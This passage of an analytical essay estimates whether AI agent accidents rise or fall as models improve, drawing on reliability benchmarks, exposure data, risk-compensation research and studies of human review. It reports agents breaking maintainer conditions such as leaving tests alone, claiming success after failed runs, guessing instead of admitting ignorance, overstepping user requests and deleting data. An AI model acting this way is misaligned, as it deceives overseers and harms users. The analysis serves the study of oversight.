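The study's main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA they were no more reliable.

**Consistency** remained low. Agents usually chose similar types of action from one run to the next but took them in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

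The tracker's scores qualify this. The four agents with accuracy above 74% have outcome-consistency scores of 0.81 to 0.87, while the ten with accuracy between 27% and 72% score 0.55 to 0.73. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because an agent's average success rate determines the lowest consistency score it can have, which is 0.36 at 80% success, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Even the most accurate agent scores 0.85, which means that over five runs it succeeded sometimes and failed other times on roughly 16% to 23% of tasks.

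**Robustness** was high for faults and changed formats, but rephrased instructions still caused some models to fail, especially on GAIA. But the fault test was mild. According to the published outline of its code, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. Only about one fault in ten persists through those retries, so an agent would see an error in roughly 2% of its calls.

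*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares how 16 models perform on ordinary tasks and on versions with hazards added to the agent's surroundings. The five best models' success rate fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, almost twice the drop of the five weakest. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the ordinary tasks but first on the hazardous ones, so a buyer who went by the ordinary ranking would have passed over the model that handled hazards best.

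The same study separates tasks that a model could no longer solve in any of four attempts from those it solved only sometimes. For every model that made four attempts, the first group accounted for more of the losses. An agent can therefore fail consistently, as well as inconsistently, once conditions change, and repeating a test in clean conditions would not reveal this.

**Predictability** improved in one respect. The confidence levels of recent models, particularly Anthropic's, match their overall success rates more closely. On GAIA, though, those confidence levels have become no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

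**Safety** improved most clearly, and it is the dimension closest to p. In the tracker's table, the least accurate agent broke a rule in 33% of tasks and the most accurate in 1%. The most common breaches were wrong charges and refunds. The severity scores show no comparable trend, so the remaining breaches don't seem to be getting steadily milder. But these scores are weak evidence either way, because so few breaches remain and an AI model judged them.

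The headline finding that reliability has barely improved can therefore mislead anyone estimating accidents. An agent that takes a different route each time, or whose costs vary, scores lower on reliability even if the variation harms no one. p depends mostly on how often an agent does something forbidden or destructive, and the newer models in the study do so much less often than the oldest.

Coding tests are less reassuring. Vrdoljak and colleagues gave a run no credit on 14 of their tasks if the agent broke a condition that the project's maintainers would insist on, such as leaving the existing tests alone. Agents broke such a condition in 80 of about 490 runs, or 16%. Opus 5.5 did so 11 times and Astra 12 times, at least as often as several models with half their average score. These breaches happened in a sandbox and would usually be easy to undo, but they suggest that skill at a task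 does not by itself keep an agent from breaking such conditions.

### Compounding errors and recovery

Long tasks magnify small failure rates. If an agent has to take n steps, each with an independent chance p of going wrong, and any error ruins the task, its chance of success is:

**(1 − p)^n**

An agent that is right at 99% of steps would complete a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so it would fail almost two-thirds of such tasks. To succeed nine times out of ten, it would need to be right at about 99.9% of steps.

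The calculation assumes that the agent never fixes an error, but capable agents often do. They run the program, read the error message and try again. If an agent fixes 90% of its mistakes, its effective failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

The coding results fit this better than simple compounding. Opus 5.5 took a median of 160 steps per run and Astra only 33, yet Opus scored slightly higher. Within each model, Vrdoljak and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of steps in a run and its score. If every extra step added a risk of unrepaired error, longer runs should have scored clearly worse.

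An agent can recover from an error only if it notices it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten models in Claude Code in which three quarters of failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. The study used older models, so the share may be lower now. An agent that reports success after failing also denies its user the chance to repair the damage.

Recovery also requires the error to be reversible. A coding agent can rewrite a faulty function, but it can't retract a sent email or restore a deleted database that has no backup. Recovery therefore raises the average success rate more than it reduces serious accidents. For irreversible actions the simple formula still applies, except that n is the number of those actions rather than of all steps. An agent that makes 100 irreversible payments, each with a 0.1% chance of error, has about a 10% chance of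 getting at least one wrong.

### Whether reliability is really improving slowly

In their summary of the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues gave three reasons they could be wrong. One is that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. To keep their expectations from influencing the list, they based it on established engineering practice and settled it before running the experiments. That protects against choosing metrics to fit the results, but another team could still reasonably weight the dimensions differently.

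Another objection is that consistency might stop mattering once agents are accurate enough. A buyer might tolerate a 1% error rate even if the errors were completely unpredictable. The researchers reply that high-stakes autonomous work would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. The retailer's refund agent from the first section makes 100,000 decisions a year, so it would make 100 errors a year at 99.9% accuracy and one at 99.999%.

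The final version of the study answers a stronger form of this objection, that sufficiently capable models will be reliable. It accepts that a perfect agent would also be consistent, but argues that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep devising harder tests. The second point is weaker for someone judging a particular agent. A company that uses an agent for refunds doesn't need it to pass next year's harder test, and the agent's failure rate on refunds can keep falling while scores on the hardest research tests stay low.

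The remaining reason is that reliability can improve quickly even if it improves more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in the preprint continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think each further "nine" will be about as hard as the last. Going from 99% to 99.9%, for example, would take about as much effort as going from 90% to 99%.

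One year of data can fit two different forecasts equally well. Suppose reliability rises from 85% to 90% in a year. If it keeps gaining five percentage points a year, it will reach 100% in two more years. But the failure rate also fell by a third, from 15% to 10%. If it keeps falling by a third each year, reliability will be about 95.6% after those two years and will never quite reach 100%.

The researchers' version is more plausible as a general rule, because developers tend to fix the easiest faults first. Still, a developer can add a nine of reliability quickly by training for it. Failures in Anthropic's simulated test of restraint fell tenfold between one model and its successor, but only halved in the test built from real coding sessions.

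### Faster gains on longer tasks

OpenAI's own use of agents shows faster progress. In March 2026, its agents completed, without human help, an estimated 23% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October the figure had doubled to 46%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The share of tasks that the agents did not complete unaided fell from 77% to 54%, a drop of 30%. At that pace, this share would halve about every 14 months, and a tenfold reduction would take almost four years.

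The 46% average also hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a human to intervene. Researchers tend to delegate more ambitious work as agents improve, so the mix of tasks may also have changed, which would make the real gain larger than the figures suggest. An uncompleted research task mostly wastes time, so these figures measure capability much more directly than they measure accidents.

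Tests of task length imply an even steeper decline. Researchers estimate the task length, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2026 update in which this length was doubling about every four months and had reached about five hours for the best model measured. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, each doubling halves its failures per hour. The failure rate would then fall to an eighth of its starting level within a year.

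Under the same assumption of a constant failure rate, an agent that completes half of all five-hour tasks would complete 99% of tasks only if they took a person about four minutes. Real agents don't fail at a constant rate, because they recover from some errors and find some short tasks hard. The four-minute figure is therefore only illustrative, but the gap explains how a model can complete impressive long projects and still be unfit to run a simple process unsupervised.

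As a rough estimate, one could assume that failures on a fixed kind of task halve every four to 14 months. The four-month figure comes from tests whose answers a computer can check, and the 14-month figure comes from real research work inside a single company. In the retailer example, p halved in a year, which is within this range. The range is unlikely to hold for open-ended work like GAIA's, where the Princeton study found hardly any gain in reliability, and it does not account for the growing number of actions that people delegate.

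### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed its deletion would affect only a test environment. A model that guesses less should cause fewer accidents of this kind, but even a very capable model can guess often. The independent tester Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, it calculates the share where the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

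Artificial Analysis nevertheless ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, on both its overall ability index and its measure of factual accuracy. A model can therefore rank high on factual accuracy and still guess when it lacks the answer.

The guessing rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, so it differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose one model knows the answer to 70 questions out of 100 and guesses on 59% of the rest. It gives about 18 wrong answers. Another model knows only 60 but guesses on 5% of the rest, so it gives two wrong answers. The less knowledgeable model would be much safer in a job where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

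These are quiz questions, so they don't show how often an agent guesses before it deletes or buys something. An agent with tools can also look up what it doesn't know. But the results fit the Princeton finding that models can improve in accuracy without getting better at identifying their own mistakes. They also show that a company cannot assume a highly capable model is cautious. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, but a company can check it by giving the agent a few dozen of the company's own requests, each missing a crucial detail, and counting how often the agent asks for that detail.

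## Estimating how much more agents are allowed to do

A halved failure rate reduces accidents only if exposure (N), the yearly number of consequential actions, less than doubles. No public source counts N for agents in general. A company can count its own agent's payments, deletions and outgoing messages from its logs. An outsider can build a rough figure from four parts:

**N = users × tasks per user × actions per task × share of actions that are consequential**

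A falling failure rate tends to raise all four. A reliable agent attracts new users, and existing users hand it more of their work. A programmer who used to ask for one function asks for a whole feature, which takes many more steps. Someone who tires of confirming every email lets the agent send them itself, so what used to be a harmless draft can now do harm. Users also give a trusted agent higher-stakes work, which mostly raises the average loss, L.

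### The break-even

If people go on catching the same share of errors, the number of accidents changes by

**(N₂ ÷ N₁) × (p₂ ÷ p₁)**

where 1 marks the earlier year and 2 the later one. If the failure rate halves while consequential actions quadruple, the result is 4 × ½ = 2, so accidents double.

Accidents decline only if N takes longer to double than p takes to halve. By the rough estimate above, failures on a fixed kind of task halve every four to 14 months. If they halve every four months, p falls to an eighth of its old level in a year, and N could grow eightfold in that time before accidents increased. If they halve every 14 months, p falls only to about 55% of its old level in a year, and N could grow by no more than 81%.

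Exposure can easily grow faster than p falls at the slower pace, and sometimes faster than it falls at the faster one. The number of people using Anthropic's Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Even the faster pace would cut p by only 23% in six weeks, so accidents would have risen by about half if the newcomers had used the agent as much and as freely as everyone else. They probably didn't, because new users tend to keep a coding agent under closer control.

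### How much freedom users give a coding agent

The evidence for that comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. The study uses two sets of data. The first comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, including the moments when a user stepped in. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. To protect privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the records instead of having researchers read them.

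| Measure in Claude Code | Starting point | Later or more experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves every action automatically | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions' experience) | over 40% (750 sessions' experience) |
| Length of the longest working periods | under 25 minutes (October 2025) | over 45 minutes (January 2026), then somewhat shorter |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
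| Working periods that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions' experience) | about 9% (experienced users) |

The first three rows suggest growing exposure. The working periods in the second row are extreme cases, since only one in a thousand lasted longer, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. These extreme periods lengthened smoothly instead of jumping when a new model came out, so Anthropic infers that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed along with better models. N can therefore rise even while p stays the same. Anthropic suggests that the later decline came from an influx of new users and a return from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

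The approval figures compare different people, so they don't prove that experience makes a given person more trusting. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that often may have been more willing from the start to let it run.

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell by 39% while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A doubled success rate can still leave many failures, even if intervening less seems a sensible response to a better tool. If success rose from 20% to 40%, for example, failures would fall from 80% to 60%, a 25% drop that is smaller than the drop in interventions.

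The other findings are more reassuring. Experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt more often, which fits a shift from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In the sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic also concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, so users have generally been cautious.

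That last conclusion also means exposure could grow a great deal before anyone released a better model. Interrupting an agent works as a safeguard only if the user acts before the damage is done, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

The 0.8% gives a first estimate of N. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions a day, or about 2,900 a year. But the sample overrepresents agents that make long runs of calls, such as coding agents that edit the same files repeatedly. An agent that books flights might make only ten calls, including one irreversible purchase, so it would barely affect the average. For a booking agent, counting its own purchases would give a better estimate.

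The study also covers only one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Anthropic could not always distinguish live work from tests, and many of the riskiest-looking actions were probably tests. In manual checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true level of supervision is probably lower than reported. Human involvement also fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

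### From reading to acting

Agents are also getting more tools that can change things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools by whether they were for perception, reasoning or action. A perception tool might search a database, while an action tool might edit a file, send an email or move money. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools grew from 27% to 65% of tool use, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or computer.

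"Use" here means downloads, counted only for the tools that Stein could match to download records. A download shows that somebody installed a tool, perhaps just to try it, but not how often an agent called it. The trend is therefore better evidence of what developers want agents to do than of how many actions agents take.

Stein also rated the stakes, using an American survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions are growing fast. The rating applies to the occupation rather than the individual action, so a file-editing tool would get the same rating whether it changed a draft or the only copy of a customer list. Stein cites a survey of practitioners in which 68% typically let their agents take at most ten steps before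 a person stepped in.

Coding agents appear to have kept spreading. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the share of projects that showed signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

### Personal agents that email and buy

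Since that study, agents with access to email and money have reached the general public. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Six weeks later, according to Meta's chief executive, more than 10 million people had set it up and a quarter of them used it every day (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask its payment processor, Stripe, to raise credit limits.

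The number of accounts is a poor measure of exposure because many people set up an agent and forget it. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, some weeks after the launch, just over 4 million people used Muse at least once a week.

A more cautious estimate starts with daily users, who are a quarter of the 10 million, or 2.5 million people. If each of their agents took one consequential action a day, N would be about 900 million a year, and a failure rate of 0.1% would produce about 900,000 errors. The one action a day and the 0.1% are guesses that someone with access to Meta's logs could replace with measured figures.

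OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, shows how reliability and exposure can increase together. The company launched Dots in September for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them to those paying $20 on 2 December. It told reporters that working with the early users had made Dots "even more reliable" (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). One of the newer models behind Dots also costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, so part of the growth in N would have come even without better reliability.

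Dots are on by default for large organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Delaying adoption therefore offers less protection, because a cautious organisation now has to switch the agents off instead of just not adopting them.

A user can also give a Dot a standing assignment, such as watching an internet bill for price rises, so the number of actions it takes no longer depends on how often the user asks for something. Some actions still need a person's approval. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that American subscribers can approve purchases through a ChatGPT wallet, and in one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot starts a refund request only after the user agrees.

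Purchases are the easiest consequential action to count. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders with merchants in Forter's network around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. These orders averaged $218, compared with $98 for purchases people made directly. Even if the failure rate had fallen to an eighth of its earlier level over the year, that increase would mean about 25 times as many mistaken orders.

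The way agents buy also changed. In early September, 15% of agents' orders in Forter's network went through shops' ordinary web pages, and the rest went through special checkouts that shops provide for agents. By late November, 80% went through ordinary pages. Muse and Grok, the agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, buy this way and together placed 72% of the orders, so the shift probably comes more from new products than from existing agents gaining permissions. Even so, more purchases depend on an agent correctly reading a page designed for people.

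Forter sells services to merchants preparing for agents, and it published growth multiples without the number of orders. The amounts are still small. Stripe recorded $20 million in agents' orders over the Black Friday weekend, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). It had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same weekend a year earlier. At Forter's average order value, $20 million would be about 90,000 orders. Lack of trust is one limit on growth. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

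Exposure eventually stops growing, which supports the case for self-correction. A retailer receives a limited number of refund claims, and once the agent handles all of them, a falling p reduces accidents again. Shopping agents are far from that limit. Their orders would have to grow 2,000-fold to equal Stripe's total for the 2025 weekend. To keep the number of mistaken orders level over that growth, p would have to halve about 11 times, which would take under four years at the faster pace and about 13 years at the slower one.

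### Risk compensation

Economists have studied a similar problem in driving. Risk compensation is the theory that people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which offsets some of the benefit. A driver with better brakes may drive faster or follow more closely.

The best-known test is economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of safety features that the US government made compulsory in the 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists them as seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a stronger windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Peltzman found no overall reduction in deaths. He argued that extra deaths among people outside the cars cancelled out the gains for people inside them, according to Robertson's summary in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977). The abstract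 of Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) describes the evidence more cautiously, as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Later researchers mostly found a smaller offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but its effect was much smaller than the protection from the devices. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.

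Studies usually find a partial offset, but its size depends on the device and the method. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) is an exception. It points out that earlier tests mostly relied on national or state totals, which can hide differences between drivers. Using data on individual drivers, it found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

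The traffic researcher Leonard Evans, in a chapter on the website Science Serving Society, describes the size of the response with a number f:

**actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change**

If f is 0, people don't change their behaviour. At −0.4 they give up 40% of the expected benefit, at −1 they give up all of it, and below −1 they end up less safe than before.

The retailer from the first section illustrates the difference between careless behaviour and extra work. The better model alone would have cut yearly harm from $20,000 to $10,000. Less careful checking would have brought it back to $20,000 with no extra claims, so f is exactly −1. Tripling the number of claims then raised harm to $60,000.

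Only the looser checking closely resembles what happened with cars. The extra claims have no good equivalent there, because a person can drive for only so many hours a day but can run dozens of agents at once. Drivers who take risks also endanger themselves, whereas an agent's user may lose little when it makes a mistake. Both differences suggest that the offset could be larger for agents than for cars, so the car studies are weak evidence that it would be only partial.

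### More accidents in total, or more per useful task

A rise in total accidents doesn't necessarily mean agents have become less safe to use. Suppose a travel company's agent completes 10,000 bookings in its first year, each with five consequential actions, and 0.2% of those actions go wrong. If nobody catches the errors, that makes 100 accidents. In the second year, the error rate halves but the number of consequential actions quadruples, so there are 200 accidents. Whether the service has become safer depends on where the extra actions came from.

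| | Bookings | Actions per booking | Accidents | Accidents per 1,000 bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| Second year, more bookings | 40,000 | 5 | 200 | 5 |
| Second year, more bookings with more steps | 20,000 | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| Second year, same bookings with more steps | 10,000 | 20 | 200 | 20 |

Accidents per useful task is the right measure for a buyer deciding whether to use an agent or choosing between two. For an agent that books travel, the measure should count completed bookings rather than actions, because an agent that takes many unnecessary steps could have a low failure rate per action and still be worse for customers. The buyer also needs the same figure for the people who previously did the work. If clerks made 15 mistakes per 1,000 bookings, an agent that makes 10 is an improvement, even if it makes more mistakes in total because the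 company now sells more trips.

Cafe Hayek (2006), an economics blog, similarly argues that car policy should weigh the risks of travel against its benefits instead of minimising deaths. It adds that deaths per mile were already falling before regulation because richer buyers wanted safer cars. That history supports self-correction, at least where the person at risk also chooses the car.

Total accidents matter more than the error rate to anyone who has to deal with the damage. A bank's complaints department needs enough staff to handle the mistaken payments, however many correct ones there were. A lawmaker needs the total to know how many people are being hurt, particularly if the victims gain nothing from the agents' extra work. If a landlord's agent handles four times as many flats and wrongly rejects twice as many applicants as a result, the error rate per flat has halved, but twice as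 many people have lost a home they should have been offered.

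## Estimating how many errors people catch

The catch rate (c), the share of errors stopped in time, depends mostly on people. Pan and colleagues studied 86 agent systems in use across 26 fields and found that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

But people's catch rates depend on how often they see errors. A reviewer who finds an error every hour will keep looking for more, but has little reason to look after a month without finding any. A more reliable agent can therefore reduce both p and c.

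### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it properly. It can lead them to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem that the system didn't flag. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found the bias in both experts and beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it. People also monitored automated systems less well when other tasks competed for their attention. A programmer who approves an agent's commands while writing an email is in the same position.

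*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the underlying problem in industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Clicking "approve" takes even less attention than writing a number.

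Experiments on visual search show how large the effect can be. Participants look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and the researchers vary how often one appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 10,000 images, those rates would mean 350 misses among 5,000 targets in the first case and 30 misses among 100 targets in the second. Targets became 50 times rarer but misses only about 12 times rarer, so weaker checking cancelled part of the gain.

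*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. As targets became rarer, people became more likely to answer that no target was present, although their ability to tell a target from a harmless object hardly changed. Professional screeners and radiologists did not reliably do better than novices. The average effect may be too high for two reasons. Small studies reported the largest effects, and the effect was stronger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, feedback that someone who approves an agent's actions seldom gets so promptly.

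Loss of skill lowers the catch rate more slowly. Bainbridge pointed out that a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring a machine may now be inexperienced. The first supervisors of an automated plant had learned the work by doing it, but their successors would not have. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely practise.

There is still little evidence of skill loss from AI. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that describes skill loss as a long-term risk for doctors rather than a direct result of using AI. If that is right, a company won't see the loss in a trial of a few months.

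### What people catch when they review AI

Much of the evidence on current systems comes from medicine. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

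Wrong advice is harder to resist when it seems well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered questions alone and then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, and in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

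*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues found an even larger effect. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

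Other studies found smaller effects. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists adopted the error and did worse as a result in only 12 of those 120. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that experts abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. That figure understates how often wrong advice misleads experts, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. The experts also made their own estimate before seeing the advice, which people approving an agent's actions rarely do.

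Reviewing an agent's finished work is harder, because the reviewer didn't follow how the agent did it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five, so a manager could not have found most of the bad reviews by asking reviewers how confident they were.

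Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people fixed. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people stay alert only briefly after seeing an agent fail.

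*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these oversteps. In another group, a model approved routine actions and referred the doubtful ones to the user, including all seven oversteps. Users still approved 46% of the oversteps.

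Another group, who could write standing rules in advance, blocked the smallest share of oversteps, about 40%. They mostly chose the rule "ask me" and then said yes when the assistant asked. But not every approval was careless. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Only seven let it announce their trip publicly.

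### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they are with a good agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which errors were rare. Anthropic published it in August, when it announced that an automated check would by default replace most permission prompts in its coding agent.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. The agent repeatedly asked them for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

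Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. Combining the check with the testers' decisions would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. It also measures the effect of a long run of prompts, not of a better model, but a better model gives its user longer runs of harmless prompts.

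The experiments so far suggest that people catch fewer errors when errors are rarer, although the tasks differ too much to show that rarity alone is the cause. The table also includes *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos.

| Study | What people reviewed | How common errors were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | An assistant's everyday actions | 7 in 18 actions | 60% |
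| *EduPanel* | Ratings of teaching videos | About 1 in 4 ratings | 44% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code with hidden defects | 1 in 3 tasks | 39% |
| Anthropic | A coding agent's commands | 1 command per session | 14% |

Anthropic's data on real use support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts for single actions, which proves little by itself because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. They do seem to read the plans, though they may often reject them because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

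Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that asks for no permission, so users catch no errors in them by reviewing individual actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' accidents with files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

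Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

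All these results call for caution. Anthropic sells the product and ran the study. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a user whose customer records are at stake. Real users might refuse more often. Permission prompts are also only one way to catch an error, since experienced users often watch the agent and interrupt it.

The flagged sessions come from real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they are not accident rates for ordinary use. In the experiment, testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did, but among flagged sessions, serious harm was only 2.6 times as common in those approved manually. The smaller ratio is the safer estimate of what a customer would gain.

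### How much careless checking can undo

The share of actions that end in an uncaught error is p × (1 − c), where p is the share of actions that contain an error and c is the share of errors that people catch. Suppose a better model cuts p from 1% to 0.1%, and its users check less carefully until they catch only 5% of errors. Uncaught errors then become more common only if users caught more than 90.5% of errors before.

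| | Careful reviewers | Careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate with the old model | 90% | 17% |
| Catch rate with the new model | 5% | 5% |
| Uncaught errors before | 0.1% of actions | 0.83% of actions |
| Uncaught errors after | 0.095% of actions | 0.095% of actions |

When a model errs a tenth as often, uncaught errors fall by 89% for careless reviewers but barely fall for careful ones. The careless reviewers get nearly the full benefit of the 90% drop in the model's errors because their vigilance was already low and had little room to fall.

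This gives a simple test for a company that is about to install a better model. Even if its staff stop checking entirely, uncaught errors will fall as long as

**p₂ ÷ p₁ < 1 − c₁**

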